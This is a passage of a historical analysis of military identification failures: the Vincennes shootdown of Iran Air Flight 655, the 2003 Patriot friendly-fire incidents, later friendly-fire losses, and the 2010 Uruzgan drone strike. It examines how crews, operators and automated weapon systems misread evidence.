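| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The computers replace its track number with one from another ship, USS *Sides* |
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | *Vincennes* sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14. A gun jams |
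| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 | Lustig tells headquarters that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Rogers soon begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | under 12 | about 12,500 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | It hits the airliner |

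When the forward gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Rogers was also directing two other warships, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west looked as if it might be guiding an attack.

The crew tried to find out whether the contact was an airliner. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that a sailor looked through the published flight schedule and reported that there was no such flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight, due to leave at 06:20, was late. According to Fogarty's list, it was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas that morning, so a correct reading of the schedule would have been strong evidence that the contact was an airliner.

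The internal radio circuits made checking even harder. One circuit was meant only for the captain and his senior coordinators, but so many others had connected to it that the sound deteriorated, and the crew had to switch back and forth between it and a second circuit. One officer gave up on the radio, jumped to his feet and called out that the contact was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

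Five radio warnings went out on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The civilian warnings addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course, speed and position or altitude, so a pilot could not easily tell which aircraft the ship meant. Fogarty thought the airliner's crew were probably not listening, because they were busy climbing and talking to two control centres. Obeying a warning was also risky. On 8 June a British Airways flight almost hit another airliner after turning as an American warship had directed.

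Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander in Bahrain, approved the attack provided that *Vincennes* warned the aircraft first, but nobody had verified the ship's report. His data link was not working, so he knew only what *Vincennes* told him and was no better placed than the crew to catch the mistake.

### The IFF code and the change of track number

An aircraft's IFF reply carries a code in one of several modes. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with code 6760 for the whole flight.

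The sailor responsible for identification checked the codes on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from one small area at a time and did not move that area with the aircraft. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator continued to pick up replies from near the airport. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, and the reply it picked up probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The indicator showed Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

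Aegis itself recorded no Mode II reply from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed the air picture to the others, challenged the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but he still believed it was an F-14. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14. The operator there denied this, and if he was right, they had counted a rumour as a second source.

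The track number also caused confusion. *Vincennes* had first assigned the airliner 4474, while *Sides* assigned it 4131. When the computers matched both numbers to the same aircraft, they kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British ship assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then entered 4474 would have seen the wrong aircraft's details.

One operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots. *Vincennes* later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although the tapes put the airliner at about 380. The reported speed may have come from the other aircraft, but that aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so it cannot explain why people remembered a much lower altitude. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between tracks on the data link. He could not recover what Rogers, Lustig and another senior officer had called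 up on their displays, so someone may still have used the old number.

### The reports of a descending aircraft

The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but in its last 15 miles the petty officer began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this in every gap on the command circuit, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. His own display would have shown the altitude rising. Lustig, who said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt" the reports, passed them to Rogers without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him.

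Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The numbers fit this well. A listener who took ranges of 11, 10 and then 9 miles for thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the same rate that General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, attributed to the reports.

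Navy doctors offered a broader explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they know what is happening may unconsciously reject or distort evidence that does not fit. The crew expected an attack, and an IFF code seemed to confirm it. After that, a descending aircraft fit their expectations better than a climbing one. The two explanations are compatible, because a simple slip is easier to miss when it confirms what everyone believes.

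The crew also made errors of memory. Several remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, a height it passed through on its way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Officials in Washington repeated the mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor.

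Bayes' rule shows why false corroboration is so dangerous. Ten airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and in the previous week F-14s had flown about one patrol a day. Suppose, generously, that every F-14 was coming to attack. The starting odds of an attacker against an airliner were then 1 to 10. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the IFF report was 25 times as likely with an F-14 as with an airliner, and a descent towards the ship 50 times as likely. If the reports were independent, the odds become

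$$\frac{1}{10} \times 25 \times 50 = 125$$

or 125 to 1 in favour of an attacker. But the second report was not independent, since the people making it already believed the first. Had they read the altitude correctly, and had a steady climb been ten times as likely with an airliner, the odds would have been 1 to 4, even with the false IFF report. The gun battle was a good reason to start with higher odds of an attack, but it did not make a climbing aircraft look any more like an attacker.

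### The view from USS Sides

The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles from *Vincennes* and tracked the same aircraft. Two of her crew saw a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and concluded that it was a "Haj flight", the crews' name for this regular service. They said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told.

Her captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat for different reasons: it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no military radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights like it had been harmless. By this reasoning even an F-14 was probably not dangerous, so he did not need to know that the aircraft was an airliner. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the patrol aircraft.

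Carlson had an easier decision because his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Still, his judgment shows that an experienced officer could doubt the threat with the information available at the time. Nothing in Fogarty's timeline indicates that *Sides* told *Vincennes* about Carlson's doubts, though *Sides* did send the airliner a last warning.

### The investigation and its critics

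Fogarty found that Aegis had worked excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He blamed stress, lack of time and the crew's distorted reports, and recommended no discipline. Crist was harsher about Lustig, who could have checked the altitude at a glance. A memo in the Fogarty file shows that the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had one officer's administrative censure withdrawn. Nobody was punished, but after the *Stark* attack the Navy had relieved that frigate's captain of command, so other captains had reason to fear missing a real attack more than reacting to a false alarm.

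Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" in the decision to fire. Crowe doubted this, arguing that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had the same duty to protect his ship. That is a reasonable defence of Rogers, but it reflects badly on the rules. If Crowe was right, an airliner on a normal flight could avoid being shot down only by answering warnings that its crew probably never heard. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies.

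According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the investigation's leaked findings blamed the operators. But equipment can work as designed and still be poorly designed. After visiting a mock-up of the room, Crowe and Carlucci thought the captain needed the vital facts on the large screen. Fogarty recommended showing altitude there and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. The tapes also show that one operator pressed the button requesting a missile guidance beam more than 20 times, while the air-defence coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

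Carlson criticised the captain and his ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he wrote that other officers called *Vincennes* "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes a dispute in June over an Iranian warship. The captain of *Sides* at the time wanted to de-escalate, and headquarters agreed and ordered *Vincennes* to back off. In his memoir, Rogers gave a different date for the incident and presented himself as cautious. He did show some restraint towards the aircraft on 3 July, waiting until it was within 12 miles although he had permission to fire at 20.

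The ship's position is harder to defend. Fogarty recorded that *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, though the censored version of his report omitted this. The rules allowed a ship to enter those waters only in pursuit of attackers who still posed an imminent threat. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him, and Fogarty accepted that Rogers had followed the rules.

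The pursuit brought the ship to within a mile of the centre of a busy airway. An airliner on its normal route would fly almost straight at the ship, but the crew counted this as evidence of an attack. They also found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, although the airway was 20 miles wide. The ship's short distance from the airport also limited the crew's time to decide. At the airliner's speed, each extra ten miles would have given them about another minute and a half.

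Crowe mainly blamed Iran, whose boats had started the fight and whose controllers had let an airliner take off towards it. But Iran's actions do not explain why the crew misread an aircraft that their own equipment was tracking correctly.

### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

The crew of *Vincennes* had trained hard before reaching the Gulf, but not in telling airliners from attackers. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, they picked out attackers among many other aircraft mainly by using Mode IV, a coded signal that identifies friendly military aircraft and that airliners cannot send. Fogarty wanted future exercises to include targets that flew like airliners.

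According to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the Navy also began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the *Vincennes* and *Stark* incidents. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego described it as a joint project with a Navy training centre in Orlando. Researchers built a six-workstation simulator modelled on an Aegis combat information center and had teams work through realistic scenarios.

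Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced officers on existing equipment. The scenarios were set near a coast during peacekeeping, and the officers had to judge many contacts. The officers were "not well served" by their systems, which supports the critics of the display design.

The team then built a prototype around two ways people make decisions. In the first, an officer recognises a familiar pattern and acts on it, which is fast but can lead to scenario fulfillment. In the second, the officer looks for the explanation that best fits all the evidence. The prototype had six modules that grouped related facts, including one that plotted a contact's altitude over time so that officers could see whether it was climbing. The researchers reported that, in trials, Navy officers using the prototype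 asked fewer clarifying questions, identified more of the important contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

These results are encouraging, but they are stronger evidence about misses than about false alarms. An officer who defends his ship more often against real threats is less likely to see it hit, as *Stark* was. To show that the displays would have saved Flight 655, researchers would also have to count how often officers fired at harmless aircraft.

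In one TADMUS experiment, training made a significant difference to team performance, but the researchers could not show conclusively that stress levels did. Laboratory stress is mild compared with that of a gun battle, so the result does not refute Fogarty's emphasis on stress. It does suggest that teams can improve without first finding people who are immune to pressure. Carlucci had promised psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

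Later work tried to combine the new displays with team training. McCarthy and his co-authors described a self-paced trainer that crews could use aboard ship while budgets and crew numbers were shrinking. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a final phase to test the displays and training together, since a better screen helps only if someone on the team looks at it and speaks up.

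## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice misidentified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. The crews trusted the system and fired, killing three airmen. The error began in the system itself, whereas in 1988 Aegis had tracked Flight 655 correctly and the crew of *Vincennes* misread it. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

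### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers work at screens. The computer classifies each object the radar tracks by its flight path and other characteristics, and is more likely to label it hostile if it doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. The soldiers are supposed to add information the computer doesn't have, such as reports from the battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries.

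Whether a Patriot battery needs an operator's approval to fire depends on its operating mode, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

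Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and a computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for semi-automatic operation.

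The RAF's inquiry estimated that the Patriot crew had about one minute to object to firing on the British aircraft in 2003, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. Neither defined when that time began, so they may have measured different parts of the same episode. The inquiry's estimate is the better guide to the whole decision because the inquiry had witness statements from both Britain and the United States.

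### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Late on 22 March, Greenwich time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

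The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their computer labelled an object coming straight at them as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals. They challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. By the board's account the crew launched the Patriot missile themselves, but their decision rested almost entirely on the computer's label.

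The Tornado was mislabeled as an anti-radiation missile because the classification criteria were too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment should have shown the battery that the Tornado was friendly. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but it lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though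 having them would have helped only if the Tornado's Mode 1 still worked after the power failure.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The procedures for returning aircraft also did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

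The crew could have waited to fire, and the board judged that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and few people would wait when a missile appeared to be heading for them.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British explanation is more convincing because it lists eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot and how the Army used it, and a silent IFF doesn't by itself make an aircraft look like a missile.

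### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A former test director quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot had done the right thing, since he may have mistaken the Patriot battery for an Iraqi one.

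*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes pilots as afraid of flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Friendly forces had now hit a Patriot battery with the kind of weapon the first crew thought they had seen.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until someone had checked the target again and readied a launcher.

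On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala in one of two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier. A Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports had made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

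There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If so, the second radar may have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. The two radars also did not provide dual phenomenology, because they were of the same kind.

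The accounts disagree about the order to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. By Hawley's account, the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the unit, heard a similar story from unnamed sources, which he reports in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Central Command and Hawley may be describing the same order, since making the launchers ready amounted to firing them. Hawley's account is more specific, and he had studied the inquiry reports. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working, so an exact reconstruction is nearly impossible.

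Hawley believes the interceptor that killed White flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, and picked up White's aircraft, which was close by.

The crew could have called up more data on the track, including its speed, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. Although a ghost track might have shown a missile's speed, another battery's experience suggests that checking was worthwhile. About 100 miles further south, Alpha Battery's screen began showing White's companion aircraft as a missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch but also had more time, and they studied the flight data and held their fire.

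The Army's investigators thought the officer in the command centre should have aborted the missile in flight, and they recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. Central Command later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

Riggs had seen false tracks on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F-18. According to an internal Army briefing, which Fort Bliss posted online by mistake, a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, and nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

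### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found three shortfalls in Patriot's performance in the war. Mode 4 IFF, the system for identifying friendly aircraft, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a common air picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days in Iraq it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

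Even a tiny error rate matters when there are so many friendly flights. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. The table changes only the error rate, keeping the nine real missiles and the 41,000 flights the same.

| Friendly flights wrongly engaged | Expected number in 41,000 flights | Share of all engagements |
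|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,050 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 4,600 | about 9 | about half |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 205,000 | 0.2 | about 2% |

Even a system ten times better would have had nearly a one in five chance of shooting down at least one friendly aircraft. The rate per observation was lower still, because the task force estimated that the region's Patriot batteries, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

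The missile symbol was also weak evidence of a real missile. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Central Command counted 15 missiles fired by Iraq, including six that Patriot units let fall because of where they would land. If there were 300 false tracks, a missile on the screen would have had about one chance in 21 of being real.

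It could still make sense to fire at those odds. If no friendly aircraft was nearby, firing at a false target would waste only an interceptor, whereas letting through a missile with a chemical warhead might kill a great many people. But the crew could not reliably tell from their equipment whether a friendly aircraft was nearby. The task force therefore wanted working IFF, a shared air picture and safe return corridors for aircraft, as well as more control for the operators.

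### Hawley on operators as monitors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought no one could do this reliably. As Patriot became more automated, its operators had become monitors who were supposed to step in when the computer was wrong, but designers had never properly tested whether they could. To step in, operators need to understand in detail how the system reaches its conclusions, and they have little chance to learn this when they rarely control an engagement themselves.

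After 1991 the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses. The Army's own inquiry criticised an emphasis on "rote drills" and considered the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also put inexperienced people in key positions and moved them on before they became proficient. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He had warned of much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

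Earlier research also suggests that the operator matters. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, found that soldiers' aptitude scores consistently affected the outcome of simulated air battles. Aptitude is not the same as expertise, but neither would make much difference if the computer did everything important.

*Machine Failing* argues that better operators would not have been enough, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the computer. It puts more weight on how the Army bought the software. Raytheon built it to fixed requirements, and soldiers tried it only when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley makes the same complaint, so the two differ mostly in emphasis.

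The crews' behaviour after White's death complicates both arguments. The next day Echo Battery, the unit that Riggs's sources said had shot him down, saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The officers had not been retrained overnight, and their new distrust of the system might have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

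### The case for automation

Hawley does not oppose automatic firing. He accepts that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each shot, and that trusting the machine too little can also get people killed. An operator who took ten seconds to check each of Echo's 15 tracks would need two and a half minutes to check them all, and some of the missiles might land before then.

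Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 was also good. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success in nine engagements, and the attacking missiles caused no coalition casualties or damage. A missed interception can kill many people, as it did in February 1991, when a Scud struck an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot failed to intercept that missile because of a timing error in its software, not because its operators were slow.

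Restoring human control can also weaken missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Units often have no time to ask when a ballistic missile is on its way, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he put down to luck.

### What changed

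The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe, described in another article by Hawley, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement, and nobody can fire by accident while getting the launchers ready. The Army also revised its software and added oversight to the chain of command. It tested a larger coordination centre at battalion level because it had recognised that two people in a van were no longer enough.

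New training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the senior officer who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

These measures did not solve the problem. When the Army tested the new software in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem was due to the software. The Pentagon's test director later concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017, when the Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot, Hawley wrote that courses had not become substantially longer, that soldiers still moved on too soon, and that similar mistakes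 recurred when tests departed from the script.

### Friendly fire since 2024

More recent losses have involved weapons other than the Patriot or weapons that officials have not publicly identified. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both crew members ejected safely.

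In March 2026, early in the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. One of the pilots ejected, returned to flying, and was shot down again by a missile over Iran about a month later, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). On 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile attacks around the Strait of Hormuz, an American aircraft shot down an F-16, whose pilot ejected. The Pentagon has since replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026).

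The losses show that American and allied forces still sometimes fail to recognise their own aircraft, more than twenty years after the task force asked for better IFF and a shared air picture. They are not evidence that Patriot still produces ghost tracks, since the F-16 was not hit from the ground and the reports on the F-15Es do not name the weapon. The reports of these losses also do not include the number of flights, which is needed to tell whether the failure rate has risen or fallen since 2003.

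## Drone video and the Uruzgan strike, 2010

On 21 February 2010, Americans on two continents followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for nearly four hours before two helicopters destroyed them, killing up to 23 of the civilians inside. People rather than software had judged the vehicles to be a threat, based on drone video, intercepted radio messages and what they expected to see. They had much more time to question that judgment than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had a minute at most to question the computer's label.

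### The growth of drone video

By the spring of 2010, American Predator and Reaper drones were flying more than 40 round-the-clock patrols and sending back nearly 1,000 hours of video a day, according to *Information Dominance or Information Overload?* (Campo, 2010). The New York Times had reported in January that Air Force drones collected about 24 years' worth of video over Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, nearly three times as much as in 2007. The 2009 total averages about 575 hours a day, so the volume was still rising quickly in 2010.

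General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said processing the video from one Predator took 19 analysts. At that rate, 40 patrols needed about 760. He expected a single drone with next-generation cameras to need 2,000.

Campo, an Air Force major, worried more about the commanders. One wall of the air operations centre for both wars showed seven Predator feeds at once, but experiments suggest most people can follow changes in only about four scenes. Senior officers watching live video were also tempted to take over small decisions. The commanders in Vietnam whom van Creveld described had needed a helicopter to do this. In 2001 General Tommy Franks, who was running the whole war in Afghanistan, spent more than 90 minutes on one suspected Taliban convoy, at times talking directly to the drone's operator.

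### Who could see what

The Uruzgan strike is unusually well documented. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US command in Afghanistan produced a file of about 2,000 pages. The Los Angeles Times obtained the transcript of the crew's conversations and radio calls, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) made it public in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning from the file and the transcript in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations).

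An Army captain leading a 12-man Special Forces team had to make the decision. His team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers had landed at the village of Khod in the dark to look for a bomb factory.

| Team | Place | Drone video | Link to the ground commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Nevada | Yes, the clearest picture | Radio, through an air controller beside him |
| Video analysts, called screeners | Florida | Yes, of lower quality | None. They sent text messages to the crew and to Kandahar |
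| Special Forces headquarters | Kandahar | Yes, of lower quality | Satellite radio and telephone, often switched off to save batteries |
| Helicopter crews | In the air or waiting at a nearby base | No | Radio, through the air controller |
| Ground commander | Khod | No | |

The ground commander had left his portable video receiver behind because it was hard to use on the move. The crew in Nevada did not know this. The commander and his air controller, an Air Force sergeant, therefore depended on the pilot's choice of words more than the pilot realised.

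### Looking for a reason to fire

At 04:54 local time an AC-130 gunship, a heavily armed transport aircraft, reported three vehicles coming south, five or six kilometres from Khod. The team had been intercepting radio messages that called Taliban fighters together for an attack. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, points out that the only connection between the messages and the vehicles was that both were in the area. The air controller replied at once that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage.

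The rules of engagement allowed an attack on people who showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force, though imminent did not necessarily mean immediate. The gunship's cameras could not make out weapons, so the controller asked the Predator crew to look for some. At 05:22 the controller admitted that the rules did not yet "fit", and the ground commander held his fire, though the gunship was ready and about to run out of fuel.

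From then on, the crew read almost everything as a sign of guilt. When the infrared camera showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, the pilot said that they were hiding weapons under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the camera operator saw it as something the Taliban do. The pilot later told McHale that the crew had seen long, thin objects perhaps 200 times, then lowered the count to about 30 weapons, and finally to one or two that the screeners had definitely identified. McHale counted three positive identifications in three and a half hours. Rifles are common in rural Afghanistan, so three among some two dozen men would have meant little, and by Holder's account the passengers had none.

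The ground commander's request for air support also changed as it was relayed. He asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews received it as an emergency call from troops in contact with the enemy. One of the crews repeated over the radio that the trucks carried "heavy weapons", which nobody had seen.

### How the reports of children changed

The screeners first reported a child at 05:36. The camera operator in Nevada doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot angrily asked why the screeners had not written "possible child". The table compares what the screeners wrote with what the pilot then told the air controller.

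| Local time | Screeners to the crew | Crew to the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | At least one child, then two children, near an SUV | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Potential use of human shields, after an apparent scuffle in the pickup |
| 07:10–07:15 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | Nothing about this assessment |
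| 07:38–07:40 | Two children, then adolescents, then one adolescent | "Two possible children", then early teens, then one adolescent |

The word "possible" does not appear in any of the early messages about children in the printed log. The sergeant who read the messages out for McHale said afterwards that every report of children before the strike had been only "possible", so the qualifier may have been implied. But the crew had no authority to add it, and they were much less strict about reports of rifles.

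At 07:38 the controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator suggested they were about twelve, the screeners agreed to "adolescents", and the controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder notes that the wording changed in those two minutes although nothing on the ground had.

The reports of children were therefore weakened, but they were still passed on. *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) summarises McHale's report as saying that the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That slightly overstates the case, because the pilot twice told the controller about possible children. A military lawyer at Kandahar drew a much better conclusion from the same reports, reasoning that if a screener could recognise a child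 in such a poor picture, the child must be fairly young.

The screeners made a serious mistake of their own when they reported "no females". The camera stayed mostly on the leading pickup, where all the visible passengers were men. The women and children were in the two vehicles behind.

### The message that never arrived

Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets that the ground commander had not wanted flew noisily overhead. The vehicles turned west, away from Khod. At 07:08 the controller told the pilot that the vehicles were either trying to flank his team or avoiding contact.

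The lead screener followed the vehicles on a digital map and saw them pass every road that would have taken them back. She wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the captain ordered the strike "based partly on her analysis", but the pilot never passed this part of it on to him.

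The pilot told investigators that he had made the conservative choice by keeping the troops at Khod safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, thought a conservative choice was one in which nobody fires. A later Air Force inquiry defended the pilot on the ground that he reported positions and left the ground commander to interpret them. That defence is weaker because the commander did not have the screener's interpretation, though it may not have changed his mind. His controller had already considered that the vehicles might be avoiding a fight, and when McHale's team asked what the people in them could have done to prevent the attack, he said they could have "travelled north".

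### Two plans at once

The headquarters at Kandahar should have helped the ground commander think. The captain on night duty had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. He acknowledged reports as they came in but added nothing to the log for two hours.

The day shift did better. Its captain called in the lawyer, who saw no hostile act or intent on the video and advised against a strike. At about 08:20 Colonel Gus Benton telephoned the commander at Kandahar, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, from the higher headquarters at Bagram, near Kabul. Petit understood him to want the vehicles attacked. Benton believed the vehicles were approaching Khod, but later admitted that he had not checked a map and had missed the direction marker on the video. Petit's staff measured the vehicles' distance from Khod as 12.8 kilometres, concluded that they had time, and arranged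 for other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

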